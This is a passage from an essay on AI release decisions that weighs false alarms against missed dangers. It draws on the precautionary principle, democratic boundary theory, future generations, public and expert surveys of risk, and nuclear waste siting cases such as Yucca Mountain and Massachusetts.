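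Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But a surgical patient can refuse the operation, and other people do not die if it fails. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people do. A launch timed for a 75-year-old would also expose a healthy 20-year-old to the risk. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that an overall judgement would need to include factors the paper leaves out, such as the risk to future generations.

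Even so, his argument exposes a gap in Shrader-Frechette's. She contrasts an industry that loses money with a public that loses lives. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, members of the public could die from either error, and a rule that favours the people exposed would not by itself determine whether to launch.

### Whether precaution defeats itself

Sunstein's general objection to precaution is that refusing a technology has risks too, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke also kills people. He thinks precaution seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

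This is a strong objection to an absolute rule, but Shrader-Frechette defends a presumption that evidence can overturn. She says decisions must depend partly on the case, including the benefits at stake. Deaths from coal smoke would count in favour of a nuclear plant, and good crash figures for freeways would count in favour of lifting California's ban. The ban is fairly limited, since Waymo's cars can still drive on city streets and the company can keep testing them on freeways with a trained specialist on board.

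Another reply to Sunstein is that a regulator can end a delay but cannot undo deaths. This is right about the decision to delay, but deaths that occur during the delay are also permanent. Whether to wait depends on how long the delay lasts and what anyone learns from it.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would kill 10,000 people. If it is safe, it will save 100 lives a month. Releasing it now would lead to 500 expected deaths. Waiting for a three-month test that would settle the question would lead to 285 (95% of 300), so the developer should run the test. If the test took a year, waiting would lead to 1,140 expected deaths, and immediate release would be better.

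That calculation treats causing a death as no worse than failing to prevent one. If causing a death is three times as bad, releasing the model now has a weighted harm of 1,500, and even the one-year test is worth running. If it is twice as bad, the weighted harm is 1,000, and the developer should release the model. Shrader-Frechette gives good reasons for counting a death from a missed danger more heavily, but they are not enough to determine whether it should count two or three times as much.

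### The weights and the people who set them

Placing the burden of proof on developers also leaves the standard of proof open. A developer might have to show that the chance of danger was below 20%, or below 1%, depending on the weights given to false alarms and missed dangers.

The presumption has a more definite meaning when evaluators can give only a range for the chance of danger. Suppose their range is 2% to 10%, and a missed danger is weighted 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, so that the model should be held back if the chance of danger is above 5%. The weights alone do not settle the decision, because this threshold lies inside the range. Resolving doubt in favour of the people exposed means acting as if the chance of danger were 10% and holding the model back.

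Resolving doubt in favour of the people exposed is sensible when a delay would mainly cause financial loss or inconvenience, as is often the case if users can turn to another model in the meantime. It is much harder to defend when people would also die because of the delay, especially if they are as vulnerable and as unable to refuse as those the model might harm.

Shrader-Frechette's reasons about who should decide do not always favour caution. She expects the public to prefer caution, but the freedom to make one's own mistakes also covers people who want more risk. Dying patients could appeal to that freedom when asking for an untested drug, and so could voters who hope superintelligence will arrive in their lifetimes. If the people exposed have the authority to set the weights, they may give missed dangers less weight than she would. Requiring an official to protect them whatever they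 want would give that authority to the official.

Both sets of reasons are compatible if caution is only the default. A regulator would hold back a model whose safety was in doubt until the people at risk, or someone entitled to speak for them, agreed to its release.

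## People who cannot be asked: future generations and other countries

Caution that lasts until the people at risk agree to a release may never end, because some of them cannot be asked. Americans are only about 4% of the people an American model could harm. The others have no vote on American law, even though the danger threshold it sets may determine which models reach them. People not yet born cannot vote or consent anywhere.

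### Everyone affected or everyone bound

In political philosophy, the *boundary problem* is the question of who should take part in a democratic decision. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes two leading answers. Under the *all-affected principle*, all and only the people a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the *all-subjected principle*, all and only the people subjected to the decision should have a say, such as those bound by a new law.

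Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that it once made sense for people in one territory to vote together, because neighbours deal with one another often, on many matters and with serious effects. Nearness mattered only because it usually went with those dealings. Now that governments and companies can strongly affect people far away, Goodin sees no good reason to confine the vote to people who live close together.

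Suppose the US Congress set a danger threshold of 20%, and attackers then used a model released under that rule against a hospital in Nairobi. Under the all-affected principle, the hospital's patients should have had a say in the threshold. The all-subjected principle seems to give them none, because the law would bind American companies but not Kenyans.

Goodin thinks the all-subjected principle also extends the vote abroad, since states claim the right to punish foreigners for acts such as counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. If Congress made it a crime for anyone in the world to attack an American hospital, the principle would, oddly, give a patient in Nairobi a say in that law, which she will never break, but not in the AI threshold that could kill her. The all-affected principle fits her complaint better, because she objects to Americans endangering her, not to their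 giving her orders.

One problem with the all-affected principle is that who is affected depends on what is decided. Holding a model back mostly affects its would-be users, while releasing it may affect anyone who needs a hospital. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading but objects that the principle then no longer draws boundaries, which was its purpose. The objection matters less for the most dangerous AI models, because nearly everyone is exposed to them anyway. The same article also questions whether people should have equal votes if their right to vote comes from their interests. Equal votes ignore, for example, that a patient in a badly protected hospital has more at stake than one in a well-protected hospital.

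*Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes F. G. Whelan's argument that democracy cannot settle its own boundaries, because a vote needs an electorate before it can begin. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory and would settle together who decides, what they decide, and where the decision applies. This suggestion is useful for AI because it could give Kenyans a say in how dangerous a model may be without giving them a vote on American taxes.

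### Risks sent abroad

Many companies act as if they owed people in other countries only what those countries' laws require. Shrader-Frechette calls this the *isolationist strategy*. When the United States tightened its asbestos rules, the Pennsylvania firm Amatex closed its American plants and opened others just across the Mexican border. Nobody there monitored the dust, the workers had no respirators, and asbestos waste lay along the road that children took to school.

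She examines four defences of such exports. The first is that equal protection would slow economic progress, which she rejects because it sacrifices some people's safety to the majority's prosperity. The second is that the benefits outweigh the harm. A chemical company defended selling a pesticide abroad that was banned in the United States by saying it was helping hungry people eat, but between 50% and 70% of the pesticides used in poorer countries went on crops for export. The third is that the recipients agreed, which she doubts for the same reasons she gave about the Appalachian miners.

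She takes the fourth defence more seriously. A company that adopts safer methods alone may lose its business to less careful rivals, and she thinks it has no moral duty to ruin itself. She concludes that governments must regulate, and that citizens of rich countries must press for this because they can and because they have benefited from the cheaper goods. AI developers make the same complaint about their rivals. Her answer gives them a reason to support common rules, but it doesn't justify letting them decide for themselves how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers.

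The comparison with asbestos is imperfect, because Amatex moved a danger away from Americans, whereas a dangerous AI model also threatens its developer's neighbours. But protection may still be unequal. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that AI models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer that tested its safeguards only in English and then sold the model everywhere would come close to following the isolationist strategy.

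Shrader-Frechette allows that fellow citizens have a prior claim on our loyalty, though not an exclusive one. How much priority they get can change the decision, and giving foreigners more weight does not always favour caution. If a missed danger would kill 1,000 people in the developer's country and 4,000 abroad, and a false alarm would kill 250, all at home, a government that counted only its own citizens would weight a missed danger 4 times as heavily as a false alarm. It would release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. A government that counted everyone equally would weight a missed danger 20 times as heavily and hold the model back, because the risk would exceed its threshold of about 4.8%. But if a false alarm would also cause 750 deaths abroad, equal counting would make a missed danger only 5 times as bad, and the government should release the model.

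### The UN's call for a common framework

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN's account, carried by allAfrica, says that Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risk that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) report that he wanted the framework within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to hold countries to that deadline.

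The UN Secretary-General's reasons resemble the all-affected principle. In July he complained that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he later said in Bridgetown that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. He also noted that 111 of the countries at the July meeting had never before taken part in a discussion of AI.

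Common tests would help countries agree on how dangerous a model is, but not on how much danger to accept. EconoTimes adds that Guterres would let national approaches differ. If the United States kept a threshold of 20% and Barbados preferred 1%, the American figure would still determine what American companies released. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on safeguards that match their risks. A baseline could include a threshold, in which case every country would have helped set the weights.

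Even so, the UN represents governments, which may want AI more or less than their people do. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote in the General Assembly. This protects small countries from being ignored, but it treats individuals very unequally.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and she would make this a condition of buying them. The switch would let Barbados withdraw its consent to using a model, but criminals elsewhere could still use that model against a Barbadian bank. Mottley also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked such a bank, which would compensate the bank but not let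 Barbados refuse the risk.

### People not yet born

Somebody could ask people in other countries, but nobody can ask people who do not exist yet, and it is surprisingly hard to say what they would agree to.

Today's decisions affect who will be born. A new AI model changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. After a century or so, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the developer had held the model back. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this difficulty the *non-identity problem*.

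Suppose the release leaves the world of 2126 poorer and less free, though people's lives are still worth living. A woman living then cannot say the release made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. She would have reason to consent to it, but she would have the same reason to consent to almost any policy that led to her birth, however reckless, so her hypothetical consent proves very little.

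Parfit thought that, if the same number of people would live either way, such a policy still makes the outcome worse if the people who do live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Building codes similarly protect whoever lives in a house 80 years from now, and a builder who ignores them is not excused because the tenants had not been born. We can therefore count harm to future people when we set the error weights. But no particular future person has a veto, so a rule requiring the consent of the people exposed cannot simply be extended to them.

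People killed in an extinction have a complaint, but the later generations it prevents never exist to make one. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a good life is a loss in itself, and the answer could greatly change the danger threshold. Suppose someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a missed danger a weight of 9, which sets the threshold at 10%. If extinction would also prevent 80 billion later lives, and each counts as much as a present one, the missed danger becomes 11 times as bad. Its weight rises to 99, and the threshold falls to 1%.

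Future people can also lose from a false alarm. If a government wrongly banned a safe technology permanently, all 80 billion would go without its benefits. If that made the false alarm 11 times as bad too, the weights would return to 1 to 9. But people born after a ten-year delay would lose little unless something irreversible happened during it, such as a war or pandemic that the AI could have prevented. Counting future people therefore gives much more support to a pause than to a permanent ban. Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence soon leaves future people out.

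### Looking back on a release

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, offers a way to take later viewpoints seriously without asking anyone's consent. The decision-maker imagines how events could turn out after each choice and looks back at the decision from later points in each scenario, judging it by what they knew when they made it. If one choice would be morally acceptable from every viewpoint, the decision-maker should take it. Otherwise, the best choice is the one whose most serious failing is the least serious.

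The method addresses a weakness in adding up expected gains and losses. Hansson observes that companies rarely defend an accident by saying they had included it in a calculation that came out well overall. They usually express regret or blame somebody else. He therefore suggests looking for the moment when each choice would be hardest to defend.

This does not mean avoiding everything one might regret. In his example, a factory owner installs a fire alarm in a temporary building, and no fire occurs. The owner can still defend the expense, because there might have been one. If the building had burned instead, the owner could have defended not buying costly sprinklers, since a fire was unlikely and the money had other uses.

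The model in the earlier example has a 5% chance of killing 10,000 people and would otherwise save 100 lives a month. Suppose now that the deaths would be abroad, the lives saved would be at home, and the test to find out whether the model is dangerous would take a year.

| Choice | What happens | What the decision-maker would have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | The model is dangerous | 10,000 deaths abroad that the test would have prevented |
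| Release now | The model is safe | Exposing people abroad to a risk for others' benefit |
| Test for a year | The model is dangerous | Very little, since the test prevents the deaths |
| Test for a year | The model is safe | 1,200 deaths at home during the test |

Counting expected deaths still favours release over a one-year test. Someone whose mother died abroad could object that their mother ran the risk and other people got the benefit. This complaint is serious under Hansson's rule that a system of risks must benefit each person exposed, but the families of patients who died during the test would have a serious complaint too. Neither choice is easy to defend, so there is good reason to look for another, such as sharing the benefits and helping foreign hospitals to protect themselves before release. A three-month test would be much easier to defend, since the delay would lead to at most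 300 deaths and the test could prevent 10,000.

The method works less well for distant generations. Hansson expects decision-makers will not usually need to look far ahead, because the effects of a choice become more uncertain with time and so give less reason to prefer one option over another. That is reasonable for most decisions, but the difference between human survival and extinction does not fade by 2300. For cases where nobody is left to look back, Hansson suggests imagining an observer who shares the decision-maker's moral standards.

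Hansson's method is also of limited use in deciding who has the authority to set these costs, because he wants people to judge by the values they hold now, which he considers the only ones that bind them. A developer that considers a missed danger only four times as bad as a false alarm may imagine looking back from 2300 and conclude that it was right to release the model. The exercise makes it harder to forget the victims, but the developer still uses its own weights to decide what it owes them.

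### Offices that speak for the future

Some governments have appointed people to speak for future generations. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius mentions such proxies as a possibility for people who cannot take part in decisions that will affect them.

A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. Those bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to meet their goals, but the commissioner cannot overrule them. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a new motorway around Newport. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, although a public inquiry had supported it. It is hard to know how much Howe influenced the decision, because the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, also cited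 the cost and the damage to the environment.

Some offices attached to parliaments have had stronger powers but have not lasted as long. From 2001, Israel's Commission for Future Generations could examine bills and slow them down by asking for time to prepare an opinion. The parliament did not appoint a new commissioner when the first one's term ended in 2006. Hungary chose an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 with powers to investigate complaints and intervene in court cases. He opposed a NATO radar station on a protected hill near Pécs, and the government eventually built it elsewhere. A reform that took effect in 2012 turned the post into a deputy's position with weaker powers. Such offices are easy to weaken when they inconvenience politicians, because the future people they represent cannot protest.

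A trustee with a narrow legal mandate may last longer. Alaska's constitution puts at least a quarter of certain state mineral revenues into a permanent fund and forbids politicians to spend the principal. The trustees have built the fund up to tens of billions of dollars. They do not need to know much about what Alaskans in 2100 will value, because money is useful for almost any purpose. The fund also pays yearly dividends to residents who can vote now, which helps it last.

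The main objection to all these proxies is that they may promote their own values instead of those of the people they represent. One commissioner might oppose releasing an AI model because future people would want protection from extinction, while another might support it because they would want cures for disease. Both could be sincere, and no future person could contradict or dismiss them. Citizens can at least object when their government misrepresents them at the UN.

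The objection is strongest when a proxy has to choose an exact ratio of false alarms to missed dangers, and weaker when a decision could be irreversible, because people with very different values will want to be alive and able to change course. A trustee could therefore have the power to delay any release whose chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe exceeded a legal limit. Legislators would still set the relative costs of the two errors by choosing that limit, but they could not quietly ignore it when a profitable model was ready.

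## How the public and experts actually weigh the two errors

Legislators choosing such a limit would want to know how much danger people will accept. Defenders of expertise doubt the value of the public's answer because they think lay people misjudge what is dangerous. Defenders of public control reply that lay people understand the dangers well enough but care about more than the number of deaths. Psychologists have studied this disagreement since the 1970s, and pollsters now ask about AI.

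### What people mean by "risky"

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein did much of the early research. In one study they told people that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, which actually killed about 15 times as many. Their paper *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985) explains these errors by *availability*: people judge an event to be likely if they can easily remember or imagine an example, and a murder is more memorable than a death from diabetes.

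These are mistakes about facts, so they support the case for experts. But Slovic and other researchers also asked what people mean when they call something risky. They gave lay people and experts a list of activities, substances and technologies, and asked how risky each was and how strictly governments should regulate it. They compared the answers with ratings of each hazard's features, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how much they dread it, and how many people it would kill in an average year and in a disastrous one.

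Experts' ratings of risk closely followed estimated yearly deaths, but lay people's ratings did not, even though their own estimates of yearly deaths were fairly similar to the experts'. Lay people gave higher ratings to hazards that they dreaded or could not control, or that might cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Opponents of nuclear power, for instance, knew that it had killed few people, but they worried about a catastrophic accident and thought the benefits were small.

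A technocrat can read this as a bias that makes people spend too much on preventing dramatic disasters and too little on preventing ordinary accidents. Slovic and colleagues read it as a difference in values, and think the lay idea of risk is richer than the experts'. The estimates of yearly deaths support the second reading, because people who already have the number roughly right won't change their minds when an expert tells them. But those estimates don't show whether people are right about the chance of a disaster. Slovic and colleagues accept that nuclear accidents are so easy to imagine, and so hard to check against experience, that people can mistake a possible accident for a probable one.

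Both readings can therefore be partly right, but they affect a release decision differently. If people think a shared disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, evaluators should give more weight to a missed danger. If people overestimate how likely the disaster is, evaluators should correct the probability and leave the weights unchanged. Shrader-Frechette (1990), in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, adds that someone who exaggerates the chance of an accident may still have a good objection to the technology, because nobody asked for their consent. She also warns that people who seem to dislike catastrophic risks may really dislike having no control over them.

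Lay people are also sometimes not cautious enough. Few residents of American flood zones bought insurance, even when the government heavily subsidised it. In experiments, people preferred to insure against small, likely losses and tended to ignore large, unlikely ones. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people have a limited capacity for worry and can't worry about every remote threat. Describing a risk over a longer period can help people take it seriously. For example, a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years.

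### Experts' errors and interests

Experts can be overconfident too. In another experiment, researchers showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how complete it was. People thought the diagram was about as complete with half the causes removed as with all of them included, and professional mechanics did little better. AI evaluators could make the same mistake with a list of ways a model might do harm.

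Slovic and colleagues also describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly, and independently of one another, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%.

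Experts also often disagree with one another. According to Shrader-Frechette, their estimates of a single risk typically differ by a factor of a hundred to a million. In 1987 the EPA estimated that people exposed to formaldehyde from pressed wood could face a cancer risk of 2 in 10,000 over ten years. Experts at Harvard called the assessment premature, while scientists at the American Cancer Society thought it too low. Shrader-Frechette concludes that experts' figures, like the public's, are perceptions of risk, though accident records can show that some perceptions are more accurate than others.

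AI researchers also have a personal stake in their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked them what pace of progress over the next five years would be best for humanity. "Much faster" was chosen by 15.6% and "much slower" by 4.8%. Their careers may make them optimistic, but so may their knowledge of what AI can do, and the survey cannot separate the two.

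A government could also get a very different estimate of the danger depending on which experts it consulted. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. It suggests that ignorance explains much of their scepticism, but people who doubt the danger also have less reason to read about it. AI safety specialists, meanwhile, often chose that work because they were already worried.

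### Public and expert views of AI

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published the answers of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts to the same questions. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. The groups disagreed more about the benefits. An expert who expects more benefit from AI will think a false alarm does more harm, even if the expert is as worried as the public about a missed danger.

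Experts once reassured the public about nuclear power, but they are not doing the same about AI. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, presented in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added safeguards. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that both experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050.

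The American public wants more caution about AI. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

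Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to asking about a trade-off. It found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Given four options for what companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

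Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern from Gallup, which found more fear for the future in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily. People in poorer countries may expect more from AI because they have fewer doctors and teachers. If so, giving foreigners a say in American thresholds might make those thresholds less cautious.

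Opinions about speed don't show how people weigh the two errors, though, because they also depend on how likely people think danger is. Someone who gives a missed danger only 4 times the weight of a false alarm would still hold back a model they thought had a 30% chance of being dangerous, while someone who gives it 99 times the weight would release a model they thought had a 0.5% chance. The less cautious person might therefore tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, and the more cautious one that it is not. People may also want a slower pace for reasons unrelated to missed dangers, such as job losses, which even a perfectly safe model could cause. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority.

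### From a stated tolerance to error weights

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, the psychologist Noetel (2026) reports a survey that asked 933 Australians more directly what risk they would accept. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Here, a false alarm means giving up those benefits when the AI would have been safe. Someone who refuses a 1% risk must consider a missed danger at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This is a lower bound, as with Altman's refusal of a 10% risk, because some of these people might also refuse a risk of one in a million.

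A person thinking only about their own lifespan would answer very differently. If they had 40 years left, they would lose 40 years in a fatal catastrophe and gain 20 if all went well. A missed danger would be twice as bad as a false alarm, so they should accept a risk of up to one in three. The Australians who refused may have been thinking of their children or everyone else, or may have objected to gambling with other people's lives at all, which would be good reasons to give missed dangers a high weight. But some may not have believed that AI would solve climate change, and a pollster who mistakes that doubt for a value judgment will overstate how bad they think a catastrophe is.

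The survey also asked about delay, and 80% supported waiting ten years for advanced AI if this would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The wait removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile for someone who thinks a catastrophe is more than about 22 times as bad as the delay. Bostrom's count of the lives that superintelligence might save implies that a ten-year delay would have to remove about 8 points to be worthwhile. The Australian respondents may care more than he does about avoiding extinction, or they may not expect AI to prevent most deaths, in which case they would lose far less by waiting.

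Noetel argues for stronger regulation and treats the results as evidence that the public wants it. The results are good evidence that many Australians will accept a long wait for safety. His headline finding, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, is less useful for judging how people weigh the two errors, because most people would want any product to be that safe and the figure does not show what they would give up for it. A more balanced survey would also ask about a delay that held up a particular cancer treatment for a known number of patients.

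### How firm the answers are

People's preferences can depend on how a question describes the same facts. Slovic and colleagues recount an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When students could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When other students read that 400 people would die for certain, or that there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble. The two pairs of options have identical outcomes, and doctors gave similar answers. People might likewise respond differently when asked about a 95% chance that AI is safe than when asked about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

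Surveys about AI also have more ordinary problems with wording. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing both AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Someone worried only about electricity bills might have agreed. Surveys of experts are open to the same criticism. About half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a probability of at least 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many questions presupposed that AI was an existential threat.

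*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited people and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in each. Offering a neutral answer did affect the results. In Pew's 2026 survey, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain why Americans are worried, but it could easily change a ratio inferred from a single question.

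People's worry about AI may partly reflect their general outlook. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) analysed answers from 5,255 American adults and found that those more concerned about AI also tended to see driving hazards as more serious. It interprets this as evidence that people's worldviews shape what they fear. That would fit the view that lay people differ in values, but the same pattern could also arise if some people are more anxious or tend to pick the more worried answer.

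People also don't always act on the danger they report. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them, while jobs and children worked best. Jain's title is too harsh, because a voter may care about extinction but think that no candidate can prevent it. AI's low ranking may also reflect the same limited capacity for worry that kept people from insuring against floods. Either way, politicians who respond only to what voters rank highest could give catastrophic risks less weight than the same voters would if asked about them directly.

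There is little evidence about whether people would change their minds after a proper discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a book talk in March 2026 to measure changes in their risk estimates and priorities. But people who choose to attend a talk on AI are unusual, and one talk is a weak substitute for hearing from both sides and arguing with people who disagree.

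A better test would give a random sample of people the same evidence about a model's dangers and benefits and ask them to choose between releasing and delaying it at several levels of risk. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly asked heart patients to choose between imaginary devices. Asking people before and after a discussion would show whether it changed the weights they give the two errors or only their beliefs about AI.

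## What the siting of nuclear waste and other hazardous facilities shows

Surveys only record what people say they would accept. Since the 1970s, governments and companies have tried to place nuclear waste, landfills and incinerators near real communities by imposing sites, offering payment and looking for volunteers. A town deciding whether to host such a facility is at least roughly weighing a missed danger against a false alarm, because it must judge whether a small chance of poisoned groundwater is worse than turning away a facility that may be perfectly safe.

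### Imposing a site: Yucca Mountain

In 1982 the US Congress promised to start taking spent fuel from nuclear power companies by 1998, in return for a fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Yucca Mountain* (2015) explains that the law set up a staged, scientific search for a permanent underground repository, to make it less politically difficult to force one on a single community. In 1986 the Energy Secretary recommended studying sites in Texas, Washington State and Nevada. The states objected, and in 1987 Congress ended the work everywhere except at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had no nuclear power plants.

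Nevada could veto the site, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override the veto. The governor used it in 2002, after the Energy Department had spent 12 years and $6.8 billion studying Yucca Mountain. Congress overrode him by 306 to 117 in the House and by 60 to 39 on the procedural motion that settled the matter in the Senate, according to PBS NewsHour's *Senate Approves Nevada Nuclear Waste Site* (2002). The American Institute of Physics quotes Senator Ben Nighthorse Campbell of Colorado, who did not oppose nuclear power but said Congress should not force Nevada to be "a septic tank for other States".

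Nevada still had ways to resist the project after losing the vote. The state had already refused the Energy Department permanent rights to the water it needed for construction. When the department applied for a licence in 2008, Nevada and other parties raised objections, and the licensing board agreed to hear nearly 300 of them. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project after that year's budget. In 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff found that the design met the safety rules, though the department still lacked the land and water rights.

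A repository takes decades to license and build, so it has to survive many elections, and a determined opponent needs to win only one or two of them. That weakens the case a defender of imposition could make for bad luck, which is that Harry Reid of Nevada became the Senate's majority leader in 2007 and used the position to fight the project.

The failure has cost the government $12.2 billion in court judgments, according to Larson (2026) in *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*. The waste sits at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. Nevada's resistance therefore left the risk with people near those sites, who had not agreed to keep the waste either.

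In 2012, a presidential commission recommended that the government look for willing hosts instead. Under non-binding agreements, Tennessee, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Utah and Idaho could take waste together with new nuclear industries and jobs (Daly and McDermott, 2026, *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help*). On 3 December 2026, the Energy Department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to start drafting host agreements (Patel, 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). All five governors have welcomed the plan, but the towns nearest the waste may see it differently.

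### The "not in my back yard" charge

People who want to build nuclear waste sites and other hazardous facilities often accuse local opponents of selfishness. They say the opponents agree that the waste must go somewhere but don't want it near them, an attitude known as "not in my back yard", or NIMBY.

Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing Perspectives on the Facility Siting Process*, call the NIMBY label unfairly pejorative. An incinerator's neighbours may lose more than they gain, even if the region as a whole benefits. Some opponents do not want the facility anywhere, because they think easy disposal removes the pressure to produce less waste. Fischel, an economist, adds that a house is usually its owners' only large asset, and they cannot insure it against a new landfill next door. Opposing the landfill is therefore rational, even for owners who think it is probably safe.

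The charge also leads officials to the wrong remedy. Shrader-Frechette observes that experts who blame opposition on mistaken perceptions tend to treat it as a public relations problem. Laws and Susskind describe the usual result as "decide-announce-defend," in which an agency and its experts choose a site in private, present it as the best technical answer, and then spend years in court. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, attributes the trouble to how little influence people think they have over decisions about risk. Researchers were testing ways to explain risks to the public but had done almost no research on how the public could tell officials and experts its own views.

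### Bargaining over a site: Massachusetts

If neighbours object to a facility because they would lose more than they gain, a developer might win them over by paying the difference. O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson (1983) proposed in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* that negotiated compensation replace the conventional siting process. Their thinking had already shaped a 1980 Massachusetts law on hazardous waste plants.

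The law required the developer and the town to negotiate. The town appointed a committee to represent it and could get a state grant to hire its own experts. As the state's highest court explained in *Town of Warren v. Hazardous Waste Facility Site Safety Council* (1984), nobody could build a plant until the two sides had a siting agreement covering matters such as safety measures and payments. But the town could exclude a plant only on narrow grounds, and if the talks deadlocked, an arbitrator could settle the terms.

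Developers proposed several plants in the years that followed, but towns fought all of them, and Massachusetts never got a plant under the law. One likely reason is that the law let towns negotiate the terms of a facility but not refuse it. Residents who did not want a plant on any terms had good reason to obstruct and none to bargain, since every concession they won brought the plant closer.

Whether this was a failure depends on whether the state needed the plant. Companies kept sending waste to other states and found ways to produce less of it, as the opponents of easy disposal had hoped. This is why Laws and Susskind make agreeing on the need for a plant the first step. A town that doubts a plant is necessary will see any payment as an attempt to buy its silence.

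### When an offer of money lowers acceptance

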